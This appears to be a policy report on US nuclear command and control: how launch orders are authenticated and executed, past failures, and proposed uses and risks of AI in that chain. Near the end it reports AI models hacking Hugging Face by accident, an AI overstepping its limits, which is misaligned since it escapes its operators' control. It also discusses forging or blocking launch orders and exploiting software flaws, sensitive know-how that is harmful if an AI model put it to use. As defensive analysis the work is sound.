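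The military does look for such weaknesses. In its *Charter for the Centralized Direction, Management, Operation, and Technical Support* (2007), the Joint Chiefs of Staff told engineers to identify "single-point failure locations" in the nuclear system and ordered end-to-end assessments of the networks that carry EAMs. STRATCOM also has a measure of whether crews will receive a valid message and do everything necessary to commit a weapon, according to *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026). The overall figure is not public.

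### A real code on a false message

On 20 February 1971, a teletype operator at the National Warning Center in Cheyenne Mountain accidentally ordered US radio and television stations to stop normal broadcasting and told them that the president had declared a national emergency. The operator was supposed to send the routine Saturday test of the Emergency Broadcast System, which the government would have used to address the public in a war, but ran the wrong tape.

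The message contained that day's correct code word, "hatefulness", which stations kept in sealed envelopes so that they could check whether an alert was real. The staff then tried to cancel the alert, but their first attempts lacked the correct cancellation code word. It took about 40 minutes to send a cancellation that included it.

Some stations interrupted their programmes, but many carried on because nobody had noticed the message or because it had arrived at the usual time for a test. This poor discipline limited the damage from the false alert, but it would have been a serious problem in a real one.

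The emergency broadcast was a civil warning and could not have launched anything. But its code word, like the code on the president's card, showed only where the message came from, not whether anyone had meant to send it.

A mid-1970s procedure, now held at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, offered more protection against this kind of slip. The caller and a controller had to exchange a challenge and reply, and the caller then had to ask explicitly for the emergency message and give an order number, date and time. It would be hard to do all of that while thinking the call was a test.

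### Fifty missiles out of contact

Early on 23 October 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman missiles, a ninth of the country's land-based missiles at the time. Five underground launch centres controlled the 50 missiles. Each centre was mainly responsible for ten, but could take over the missiles of any centre that failed.

Faulty equipment at one of the five centres began sending signals at the wrong time, which disrupted the network all five used to communicate with the missiles. Crews restored contact after about 45 minutes, and the Air Force sent security teams to check the silos. Investigators traced the problem to a circuit card that maintenance staff had installed incorrectly.

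This is a clear case of common-cause failure. The designers provided five launch centres so that the loss of one would not matter, but one malfunctioning centre interfered with the other four. It would have done much less harm if it had gone silent.

An EAM could still have reached the crews that morning, since the break was between them and their missiles. The Air Force said it could have launched the missiles from an aircraft, using a radio link that did not depend on the failed network. If that is right, the outage left the president's options largely intact.

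### AI that chooses the route

The clearest official proposal for AI in this part of the system is to use it for routing. Major General Ty Neuman, then in charge of planning at Air Force Global Strike Command, told a 2025 conference that AI should find the "fastest and most secure pathway" from the decision-maker to the forces. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports his argument that signals will go in so many directions, some of them compromised, that a human operator will not be able to choose between them.

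Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, make the best case for this idea. Software that constantly monitored the network could find good routes and set up new ones around damage. They consider this relatively low-risk and probably stabilising. A government that expects its communications to recover from an attack has less reason to escalate as soon as it loses a link.

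Operators already plan to send the order itself, though, by every route at once, which they can do because an EAM is so short. It then arrives if even one route works. A program that picked a single route could never do better than this, and could match it only by picking a working route every time. Choosing a route makes more sense for traffic that is too large to send everywhere, such as video conferences and sensor data.

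Building a new route is more useful. In the earlier example, a sixth independent route would raise the chance of delivery from 99.0 to 99.6 per cent. Operators could get most of that benefit safely if the software could add routes but never remove one, and if the original five worked without it. They would then lose only the extra route if the software failed. Requiring every message to pass through the software would put all six routes at risk.

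Neuman also wants a person in the loop to make sure the transmitted data is "exactly right". That person could compare the message sent with the one received, but could not check the choice of route if, as he says, no human operator can tell which routes are safe.

### AI that watches for interference

Software could also learn what normal traffic looks like and flag jamming, false signals or failing equipment. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force told the same conference that AI could use past data to predict interruptions and plan maintenance. This makes sense in peacetime, when engineers have plenty of data and time to investigate an alert.

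A program that detects jamming and fake signals is less reliable in a nuclear war, because developers would have only simulated data for those conditions. Nuclear explosions can disrupt radio signals over large areas, and the program might mistake that for deliberate jamming, or treat a weak but genuine signal as a fake. Operators can keep using the route if the program only warns them, but if it shuts the route down, a false alarm cuts them off just as an attack would.

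Hruby and Miller recommend trying such tools in less dangerous military systems first. They also point out that AI gives an attacker another thing to tamper with.

### AI that drafts or checks the order

Officials have said much less about using AI to write an EAM. Hays suggests that language software could reduce delays and errors when people and machines exchange information, but does not propose using it to draft launch orders. If the president picks a prepared option, a language model would have little to do, because staff need only look up the right entry and fill in a form. Engineers can write ordinary software to do that and test it completely.

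The temptation to use AI is greater when the president wants something that is not on the list. General Cotton said in 2024 that once a president had told him the goal, he would rather come back with options in "a couple of minutes" than in a couple of hours. He was talking about planning, and he ruled out letting AI make the decision. But saving that much time would probably require software to help turn a president's wishes into targets, weapons and launch times.

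Suppose the president says, "Hit the two northern air bases, but leave the one next to the city unless they fire again." A model might produce an order that includes all three bases, or one that omits the condition. The order would still be in the correct format, and any plain-language summary would read well. After officers added the codes, a wrong message would carry genuine codes, as in 1971.

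The Joint Chiefs of Staff's charter rightly requires improvements to the system to ensure that "no action other than presidential-intended action will be taken". The crews cannot ensure this, because they never heard what the president said. The officers in the command centre are the last people who can, and they have a minute or two to do it.

How officers check the software's draft strongly affects how many wrong orders get through. Suppose, for illustration, that the software mistranslates one decision in 1,000. A second officer who heard the president and independently works out what the order should say might catch 95 per cent of the mistakes, leaving one wrong order in 20,000. An officer who reads the finished draft to see whether it looks right might catch half, leaving one in 2,000. Better models would make fewer mistakes, but they could also worsen automation bias.

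AI may be more useful for checking the order than for drafting it. A program could compare the encoded message with a transcript of the conference and warn the officers if the two seem to differ. It would need to use a different model from any that helped with the draft, since two copies of the same model might make the same error in interpreting the president's words. It should also be unable to block the message, or it would become another single point of failure.

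The most direct check is to decode the finished message, put it into plain words and read it to the president before sending it. This might take 20 seconds. It is not publicly known whether the current procedure includes this check.

Any of these tools would also complicate testing. The 2007 charter requires the Joint Staff to certify a system that distributes EAMs when it is new or has undergone "a significant modification". Retraining an AI model can change its behaviour throughout, even if the equipment and other software stay the same. If every update counted as a significant modification, the military would have to either recertify the model each time or run an old one for years.

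## How crews check an order and carry it out

An emergency action message reaches a crew as a string of characters. Two people have to decode it, check that it is genuine, unlock the weapons and fire them. Most public accounts of these steps date from the Cold War or the 1990s, so some details have probably changed.

### At a missile launch centre

Two officers staff each underground launch centre for Minuteman missiles. Both decode the message, and they continue only if their results match. If it is a launch order, they open a safe that holds the launch keys and the authenticators, which are codes that the military distributes in advance in sealed packets. The safe has two locks, and each officer can open only one. The officers then open a packet and compare the authenticator with the code in the message.

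A match shows that the sender had access to the right codes. The military keeps these codes, so the sender is not necessarily the president. Blair, who was on duty in a Minuteman launch centre in 1973, writes that crews like his could not have distinguished an order approved by the president from an unauthorised one sent with genuine codes.

After the check, the officers select the targets in the chosen war plan, enter the unlock code and turn their keys together. The key switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Blair and his crewmate practised this so often that they could launch within one or two minutes of receiving an order. He warns that a single wrong digit could change the war plan, so that the missiles would destroy Moscow instead of missile sites in Siberia.

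When a crew turns its keys, it casts a launch vote, and the missiles normally fire only if two of the squadron's five crews vote. According to published accounts, a single vote can also launch them, in case an attack has destroyed the other launch centres. That vote starts a timer, and the missiles launch when the timer runs out unless another crew cancels the vote.

### On a submarine

The Naval Submarine League article *Crimson Tide* describes the procedure on a submarine in unusual detail. Mel Lyman, a retired Navy captain, wrote it in the late 1990s to correct a film about a mutiny over an unclear launch order.

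The crew decodes the message to learn which forces should fire, at which targets and when. The code in the message must match a sealed authenticator "bit for bit", and two people control access to the authenticator. According to Lyman, the message must also make sense in the context in which it arrives. The captain then announces over the loudspeakers that the release of nuclear weapons has been directed, and the executive officer makes a similar announcement over a separate telephone system. The missile technicians act only if they hear both announcements. Exercises use different wording and never include the announcement of a real release.

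For decades submarines had no coded lock, because the Navy argued that a launch already needed too many people for a few rogue officers to carry one out. In 1992 a government commission recommended locking up a critical part of the launch system, and the Navy chose the captain's key. Since October 1997 the key has been kept in a safe, and the crew can work out the combination only from a value in the launch message.

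A team on shore sets the combination, working in two groups that each know only half of it. This is called split knowledge, meaning that no single person knows enough to complete a critical step. The safe also has two locks with the same combination, and either one opens it, so a jammed lock would not prevent a launch.

The commission still thought a rogue crew was an unrealistic danger. Lyman says the main benefit of the safe combinations is that they give the captain a second proof that the order is valid. Separate organisations produce the authenticators and the combinations and deliver them by separate routes, and only the highest levels of command hold both.

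### On a bomber, and how long each force needs

Less is publicly known about bomber crews. They also check an order against authenticators, and their weapons have their own coded lock. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes a "Code Enable System" that keeps the arming circuits of bombs and cruise missiles from working without the right code. Bombers can take off before the president has decided whether to attack, and the president can call them back until they release their weapons.

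In Blair's timeline for a response to a Russian missile attack, the launch order goes out to crews 18 to 20 minutes after the Russian launch.

| Force | What happens before launch | First weapons leave, after the order goes out |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Crews check the order, set targets, unlock the missiles and vote | About 2 to 4 minutes |
| Submarines | Crews check the order, rise to about 150 feet and start the missiles' guidance systems | About 15 to 22 minutes |
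| Bombers | Crews check the order and fly within range | About 8 to 12 hours |

A submarine then fires one missile every 15 seconds, so it would need just under five minutes to launch 20. Land-based missile crews can query a strange order by telephone but have almost no time to do so. Submarine crews have more time, but they normally avoid transmitting.

### What a coded lock can prevent

A permissive action link (PAL) keeps a weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code. The first PALs, in the 1960s, used a four-digit code split between two custodians and took between 30 seconds and two and a half minutes to unlock. The armed services opposed PALs at first.

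The United States installed the locks partly because it kept nuclear weapons in Europe for allied aircraft and missiles to deliver. The 1996 manual describes a further safeguard, under which the American unit guarding such weapons hands them over only after valid orders arrive through both the NATO and US chains of command.

The manual describes a PAL only as a way to "delay" someone who is trying to detonate a weapon without authority. The delay gives security forces time to recover a stolen weapon.

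| Situation | Does a PAL help? |
|---|---|
| A thief takes a weapon but does not have the code | Yes, by delaying the thief |
| A crew tries to arm a weapon without an order | Yes, if the code comes only with the order |
| Lightning or a fire sends stray current through a weapon | No, other safety devices deal with this |
| An insider sends an order with genuine codes | No |
| The president orders a strike because of a false warning | No, the code arrives with the order |

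Devices called stronglinks protect against accidents. *Nuclear Matters* (2008), an older edition of the Pentagon's handbook, describes two in each weapon. One closes the firing circuit only after it receives a pattern of long and short electrical pulses that indicates human intent, and the other only after it receives a pattern that matches the weapon's expected flight. A wrong pattern locks the switch. The *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2016* repeats the requirement that the pattern for human intent "cannot be stored in the weapon and must be entered by a human being".

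A lock is also useless if everybody knows the code. Blair claimed in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the Minuteman unlock code to eight zeros until 1977 to avoid slowing down a launch. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that nobody had ever used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman missile. Hays, drawing on a 1991 National Academies study, writes that the highest levels of command are now believed to hold the codes tightly.

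### The always/never trade-off in numbers

The two-person rule applies throughout nuclear operations. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-72 Nuclear Operations* (2015) requires two people whom the service has certified as reliable. Both must know the task and be able to spot a mistake promptly.

Suppose one person wrongly accepts a bad order once in 1,000 times, and wrongly fails to carry out a good one once in 100. A bad order here means a forgery, a garbled message or an exercise message that someone has mistaken for a real one. If two people have to agree and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both accept a bad order is

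0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one in a million. But a good order now fails if either person fails, and the chance of this is

1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.02

or about 2 per cent. Adding the second person makes it a thousand times less likely that the crew will accept a bad order, but nearly doubles the chance that a good one will fail.

| Who has to agree | Bad order accepted | Good order fails |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
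| Two people | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2% |
| Three people | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 3% |
| Any two of three people | 3 in 1,000,000 | 0.03% |
| Two people who share half their mistakes | 1 in 2,000 | 1.5% |

Launch votes work like the arrangement in the "any two of three" row. If each of five crews fails on a good order 2 per cent of the time, the chance that fewer than two vote to launch is less than one in a million. The chance that two crews accept a bad order is about one in 100 billion. Voting therefore reduces both risks, which adding a second person to a single crew cannot do.

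The last row of the table is probably the most realistic. Two officers in the same room have the same training and read the same message, and the junior one may defer to the senior one. If they share half their mistakes, they are 500 times as likely to accept a bad order as two independent people. Five crews that all receive the same convincing exercise message could also make the same mistake.

The error rates are secret, and the military may not have calculated an overall figure. The Air Force simulates Minuteman launches twice a year and tests the airborne backup. But according to Hayes's analysis for the Nautilus Institute, STRATCOM does not combine its measure of how well crews receive and carry out orders with its figures for weapon reliability. The standards for accidents are much clearer. According to the 2016 handbook, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation in normal conditions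 must be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime.

### What a person adds beyond matching codes

Software could compare two codes more reliably than a tired officer, but a person is more useful when the codes match and something else about the order seems wrong.

John Bordne, a former Air Force missile crewman, said that his crew on Okinawa received an order to launch nuclear cruise missiles early on 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, and that all the codes matched. Captain William Bassett, the senior officer, was suspicious because he expected a launch order to come only at DEFCON 1, the highest alert level, which US forces had not reached. He was also suspicious because most of his crew's targets were outside the Soviet Union. He stalled, asked for the message again and demanded either a higher alert level or an order to stand down. The crew then received an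 order to stand down.

Aaron Tovish published this account in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2015. He reported that a Japanese journalist had found a second veteran who supported it anonymously. But Bassett had died, and no public document confirms the story. The military newspaper *Stars and Stripes* then interviewed other veterans of the unit, who said the incident never happened and the account did not fit the launch procedures.

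The evidence is too weak to treat the story as established, since it comes mainly from one named witness speaking decades later. A mistaken launch order is still plausible. Blair says he knows of an exercise in which STRATCOM accidentally retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one, but he does not say when it happened or how the crews reacted.

The Air Force has not encouraged officers to ask about more than the codes. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, a trainee missile launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course, argued that he did not need to know, and later forced him out of the service.

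The Air Force's concern was reasonable, because an officer underground has no way to assess the president's mental state, and an enemy might doubt a deterrent that depended on every crew doing so. But Hering had found a gap in the procedure, since nobody was clearly responsible for answering his question. Removing him probably discouraged other officers from asking the same thing.

Blair thinks crews would do very little to stop a mistaken president. A typical missile officer carried out hundreds of mock launches, and Blair and his colleagues signed statements that they were willing to launch without reservation. During the worldwide alert of October 1973, Blair sat with his keys and codes ready, unaware that President Nixon had gone to bed and that other officials had ordered the alert.

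The voting rule supports his view. Two votes are enough, so a launch would go ahead unless at least four of the five crews refused. If each crew independently had a 50 per cent chance of refusing, the missiles would still launch 81 per cent of the time. The rule protects against a rogue crew much better than against a mistaken order with valid codes.

Crews are therefore a weak check on a president who acts on false information, especially during an attack. They may be a better check on an order that does not fit the situation, such as a launch order on a quiet day with no change in alert level. Lyman's condition that an order must make sense in context suggests that submarine captains were expected to notice such a mismatch. Software could enforce a simple version of this check, for example by rejecting any launch order that arrives when forces are not at DEFCON 1, but it would also reject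 a genuine order after a surprise attack. Bassett, if the story is true, was able to ask for clarification before deciding.

### AI as a second checker

AI has little to offer for matching codes, because a short conventional program can check whether two codes match exactly. A machine-learning system might be worse, since it could guess at a garbled character and make an invalid message look valid.

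AI could be more useful for judging context. It might detect that an order arrived during a scheduled exercise or conflicted with the alert level. These are some of the cases in which a thoughtful officer would hesitate.

The danger is automation bias. Cadets in the West Point experiment by Kahn and colleagues switched to wrong AI advice about 8 per cent of the time. Suppose the AI approves a bad order once in 1,000 times, and an officer who sees its verdict accepts the mistake 8 per cent of the time. Together they would accept a bad order about once in 12,000 times instead of once in a million. The real effect would probably be smaller, because codes are much easier to compare than the aircraft in the experiment. Judging the context of an order, however, has no such clear answer.

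Officers would judge an order more independently if they recorded their own verdicts before seeing the AI's. A disagreement could then prompt them to query the order if they had time.

### AI as a monitor

Software that monitors the weapons is easier to justify. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023) lists nuclear weapon surety, meaning safety, security and control, as one of four areas where AI could reduce nuclear risk. Hays suggests AI could detect anomalies and track the status of weapons in real time. A program that detected a failing part or an unexpected attempt to enter a code would help meet both parts of the always/never requirement. As with warning data, the crew should still be able to see the original readings.

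Monitoring the crew is harder. Suppose software checked officers for signs of exhaustion or instability and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the healthy ones on each shift. With about 90 missile officers on duty, it would flag roughly one per shift, and a supervisor could easily send a replacement. But during an attack, nearly every officer would be frightened, and a model trained on peacetime behaviour might flag many crews at once. If it could lock them out, it could prevent an authorised launch.

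A monitor might also wrongly flag an officer for asking Hering's question if the Air Force trained it on personnel records of past decisions about which officers were unreliable.

### AI as a crew member

Replacing one of the two officers with an AI would save staff and might reduce simple errors, but it would also remove the person most likely to notice the other officer acting strangely. If the remaining officer controlled what information the AI received, by typing in the message or choosing which data to show it, that officer might effectively control both keys.

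The five crews in a squadron would also be less independent if they all used the same model, because every copy would receive the same message and make the same mistakes. The table below keeps the earlier error rates and assumes that the AI is as accurate as a person.

| Crew in each of five centres | Bad order gets two votes | Good order gets fewer than two votes |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 1 in 100 billion | Less than 1 in a million |
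| One person and a shared AI model | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 |

The AI is no less accurate than the officer it replaces, but a good order is now more than 10,000 times as likely to fail, because the crews' checks can all fail for the same reason (another common-cause failure). Crews could try again, but the AI might give the same wrong answer each time.

McDonnell and colleagues also warn that operators may lose skills when AI does the work. An officer who had rarely checked an order without AI would be a poor backup if the AI failed.

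### What "positive human action" would mean

Hays notes that Congress has said AI should not compromise "the principle requiring positive human actions in execution" of a presidential decision, but the phrase is useful only if it rules out some uses of AI.

The easiest way to test whether a launch needs a positive action is to ask whether the weapons stay locked if the officers do nothing. If software launches them unless somebody presses a cancel button, the launch needs no positive action, even though a person is watching the whole time.

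The stronglink for human intent, a switch that responds only to a pattern of pulses, almost enforces this rule physically, but it cannot detect who entered the pattern. If software could store and send the pattern, it could close the switch without any person intending it. The officers therefore have to supply something the software cannot obtain, such as a physical key or a code from a sealed packet.

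The two officers also need to know what they are approving. An officer who turns a key because a screen displays "order valid" has not checked the order. For turning the key to count as a separate check, each officer would need the original message, their own authenticator and a way to stop the launch that does not depend on the software.

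## Codes, software and AI-assisted attack

A missile crew authenticates a message by comparing its code with a sealed authenticator. This works only if nobody but the real sender could have produced the code. The three main ways to make a message hard to fake are a secret code shared in advance, a keyed checksum and a public-key signature. AI helps a forger much more against some of these than others.

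### Three ways to authenticate a message

The simplest method is a shared code. The sender and receiver hold copies of the same random string, and the receiver accepts a message that contains it. If the code has eight characters and each can be any of 32 symbols, the number of possible codes is

32⁸ = 2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion

A guess therefore has about a one in 1.1 trillion chance of being right. A cleverer guesser does no better, because a random code has no pattern to find. A million guesses would raise the chance to about one in 1.1 million, but the receiver would notice the failures long before then.

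This protection depends on the code being random and staying secret. A faulty random-number generator could produce predictable codes, and an insider could copy even a random one. The code also has no connection to the rest of the message, so a receiver who checks only the code can't tell whether anything else has changed.

A keyed checksum, or message authentication code (MAC), solves that last problem. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a short tag from the whole message, and the receiver repeats the calculation to see whether the tags match. In one of the simplest versions, the key is a pair of random numbers, a and b, the message is a number m, and the tag is

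t = (a × m + b) mod p

where p is a prime number and "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. If p is 31, a is 7 and b is 12, then message 5 has the tag 16, because 47 leaves a remainder of 16. Message 6 has the tag 23.

Suppose a forger sees message 5 with its tag and wants to send message 6 instead. Each of the 31 possible values of a, paired with a different value of b, fits what the forger has seen and gives a different tag for message 6. The forger can only guess, with a 1 in 31 chance of being right. If p were about 1.1 trillion, the chance would be one in 1.1 trillion, and no computer or new mathematics could improve the forger's odds. But the sender can use each key only once, because anyone who saw the tags for both messages could subtract 16 from 23 to get a, and then work out b.

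Most everyday MACs reuse one key for many messages. They run the key and message through a cipher such as AES, or a scrambling function such as SHA-2. This is more convenient, but its security depends on nobody finding a shortcut for breaking the cipher or function.

With shared codes and MACs, anyone who can check a message can also fake one, because the checker holds the same secret as the sender. Public-key signatures avoid this because the sender signs with a private key, while everyone else holds a public key that lets them check signatures but not create them.

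In RSA, the best-known system, the public key contains a number n that is the product of two secret primes. In a toy version, n is 33 and the public key also contains the power 3, so the receiver checks a signature by cubing it. To sign the number 4, the sender raises it to a secret power, 7, and takes the remainder after dividing by 33, which gives 16. The receiver cubes 16, takes the remainder again and gets back 4. Anyone who works out that 33 is 3 × 11 can calculate the secret power.

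Real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long. In 2020 researchers factored one with 250 digits, or 829 bits. For the best public factoring method, the work grows roughly in proportion to

exp(1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3))

By this estimate, breaking a 1,024-bit key takes about 200 times as much work as factoring the 829-bit number. US standards stopped allowing new signatures with keys this short after 2013. Breaking a 2,048-bit key, the usual minimum today, takes about 230 billion times as much work as factoring the 829-bit number. More computers and better programming will not make up for a difference that large, but a better factoring method could.

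Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and in 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could do it quickly. Post-quantum cryptography replaces factoring with problems that should be hard even for a quantum computer. The main US standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

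The table below compares the methods. The last column assumes very-low-frequency radio carries 50 bits a second, the same illustrative speed as in the earlier calculation.

| Method | Who can create a valid check | What could defeat it without stealing a secret | Time to send the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-character shared code | Anyone with the code | Only a lucky guess | 0.8 seconds |
| One-time MAC with a 40-bit tag | Anyone with the key | Only a lucky guess | 0.8 seconds |
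| Reusable MAC with a 128-bit tag | Anyone with the key | New mathematics against the cipher | 2.6 seconds |
| RSA signature, 2,048 bits | Only the holder of the private key | Faster factoring or a large quantum computer | 41 seconds |
| ML-DSA signature, smallest version | Only the holder of the private key | New mathematics against lattices | 6.5 minutes |

A post-quantum signature would be far too slow for an urgent order on a channel like this, but a short code would add less than a second. The method used to protect emergency action messages is secret.

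### The cryptographic findings of 2026

The first results came in July, in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The company's researchers used an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and to improve an attack on a reduced version of AES. The AES attack covered seven rounds of scrambling, and the full cipher has at least ten. The HAWK research took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. Neither result affected any system in use.

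On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum attack on the kind of lattice problem that underlies two new US cryptography standards. As these lattices grow, the difficulty of breaking them rises much more slowly than experts had believed. But the attack is far from practical at the sizes in use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of either standard. The group expects researchers to improve the attack but still recommends moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far less effort. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics of the two standards over the long run.

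Two days later, the National Security Agency (NSA), which sets cryptographic rules for the most sensitive US government networks, disclosed a separate problem. AI companies had reported discoveries that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (NSA statement, quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The agency told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum cryptography. The NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

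On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), cleared up some of the resulting confusion by confirming that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice research. He would not identify the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) also reports that Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness, which would remain "the domain of national security".

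On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They also now plan to switch their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

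Outsiders disagree about how serious this is. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography was affected. Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they spoke two days before the companies' statement. Prince may just have been recommending caution, since both families of algorithms are due for replacement anyway.

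### What is known about nuclear command

The NSA's call applies to nuclear command in general terms. Under federal law, systems that command and control military forces are national security systems, and Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, say the call is aimed at the operators and suppliers of the government's most sensitive classified and military networks. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for these systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. An executive order earlier in 2026 moved the deadline for the whole federal government from 2035 to 2030.

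No government or company has publicly linked the new weaknesses to nuclear command. The public does not know which algorithms the weaknesses affect, or which ones protect each nuclear communications link. Public accounts of the president's card and the crews' sealed packets describe codes distributed in advance, which better methods of factoring large numbers would not help anyone guess. But they do not explain how the military protects the links that carry the message, or the software updates for the equipment at each end.

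The NSA also warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt it later. This threatens secrecy more than authentication. Someone who learned to fake a signature in 2035 could not insert an order into a crisis in 2027, but they could read a recorded message about war plans, which might still be useful. Long-lived equipment faces both problems, and the NSA warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*).

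### More software to trust

An attacker who cannot break a code may be able to compromise the computer that checks it. Older nuclear systems gave attackers few ways to do this because they ran small programs on machines with no connection to outside networks. Until 2019, one Air Force system for sending messages to nuclear forces still used eight-inch floppy disks. Modern replacements can carry much more information and reroute it around damage, but they use networks that work like the internet and run far more code.

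Dunnmon (2017), in *Project on Nuclear Issues*, gives a rule of thumb of one error per thousand lines of code. The Linux operating system, which US missile submarines use, had about 15 million lines in 2011, which would mean roughly 15,000 errors. Most errors do not affect security, but nobody can be sure of finding every serious one. Dunnmon also warns that isolation from outside networks is less complete than people assume.

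Security engineers try to limit the damage by keeping the trusted computing base small. This is the set of parts that must all work correctly for a system to stay secure. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, apply the idea to nuclear deterrence, which requires that authorised people can always detect a threat and launch a response, and that unauthorised people can never launch. The trusted computing base therefore covers every system whose failure could break either condition, including the warning sensors.

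Adding a learned model makes this base larger in ways that are easy to overlook. Take a program that compares two eight-character codes. It has about 10²⁴ possible pairs of inputs, too many to test, but an engineer can read its few lines and prove that they are correct. A program that raises an alert when a heat reading passes a threshold is almost as simple. If a machine-learning model replaces the threshold, operators have to trust the following as well:

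- the data that developers used to train it, and the people who labelled that data
- the software that ran the training
- the file of learned numbers, often millions or billions of them, that determines how the model behaves
- every later update to any of these

An engineer cannot predict what a model will do with a new input by reading the numbers it learned in training. Avin and Amadae add that attackers can craft inputs, known as adversarial examples, that reliably make a model give the wrong answer. No robust solution existed when they wrote in 2019, and there is still no general one. Adversarial examples work even when the code has no errors, so a perfect audit of the software would not find this weakness.

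The core systems of nuclear command get the most protection, and their operators have been reluctant to add machine learning. Avin and Amadae worry more about peripheral systems, such as simulators for testing war plans, satellites that relay images, and the news networks that officials read. These systems get less scrutiny and are more likely to use AI. Some of them, like the AEHF satellites, serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an attacker might damage a nuclear link by accident.

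### AI that finds software flaws

AI has become very good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview could independently find and exploit them in a wide range of programs. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, so only trusted testers would initially get its most powerful cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

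AI models have also broken into real systems by accident. In July 2026 OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent this, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). In August more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports. NCSC's *Cyber chief* says British critical infrastructure has up to two years to prepare. Unlike the NCSC, AI companies have a commercial interest in such warnings because they sell tools for defence.

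None of this is direct evidence about nuclear systems. Hugging Face is on the internet and runs software largely familiar to outsiders, whereas a launch centre runs secret code on isolated equipment. An attacker would first need a copy of that code or a way in, and AI could help with both. Avin and Amadae describe how a state could use machine learning to search procurement and logistics records for clues about an adversary's equipment. They thought AI would mostly make existing kinds of attack cheaper and harder to trace, which could be enough to make an "effectively secure" system insecure.

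The following calculation is illustrative. Suppose one error in 100 is serious, and an attacker has a chance q of finding each serious one. If a program has λ serious errors on average, the chance that the attacker finds at least one is

1 − e^(−λq)

Better AI raises q for the attacker, while an audit by the defender lowers λ.

| Program | Average number of serious errors | Attacker succeeds if q is 5% | Attacker succeeds if q is 20% |
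|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million lines | 150 | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| The same program after an audit removes 90% of errors | 15 | 53% | 95% |
| 15,000 lines | 0.15 | 0.7% | 3% |
| The same small program after the audit | 0.015 | 0.07% | 0.3% |

In this example, a small unaudited program is much safer than a large one after a very good audit. The comparison somewhat overstates the large program's risk, since many of its errors would be in parts that an attacker could not reach. But it shows why engineers should keep the part that checks launch orders tiny, even if the communications network around it is huge.

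### Forging, blocking and corrupting

An attacker could try to forge a launch order, block a real one, or corrupt the information that leads the president to give one. AI probably helps least with forgery, which is often the public's main worry.

A forger has to produce a message with the right codes and then get it past two people who might wonder why it has arrived. Even a very capable AI could not realistically guess a random code. Stealing one means reaching secrets that the military keeps offline, or persuading an insider to reveal them. An attacker would have a better chance of exploiting a flaw in the software that handles the codes, which is another reason to keep that software small. Dunnmon cites claims Blair made in 2004 that the missile network had weaknesses, including one that might have let someone introduce a phony order. Those claims are over 20 years old and are weak evidence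 about today's system, but they are a reminder that designers can overlook a way in.

Blocking a launch order requires no codes, but the attacker must stop every route to the forces at the same moment and keep them all out of action long enough to matter. AI could help an attacker find a flaw in software that several routes share, so that one attack could stop all of those routes. The attacker would still have little chance to rehearse, and a failed attempt could reveal the flaw to the defenders. Jamming and physical destruction remain serious threats, but AI changes them less.

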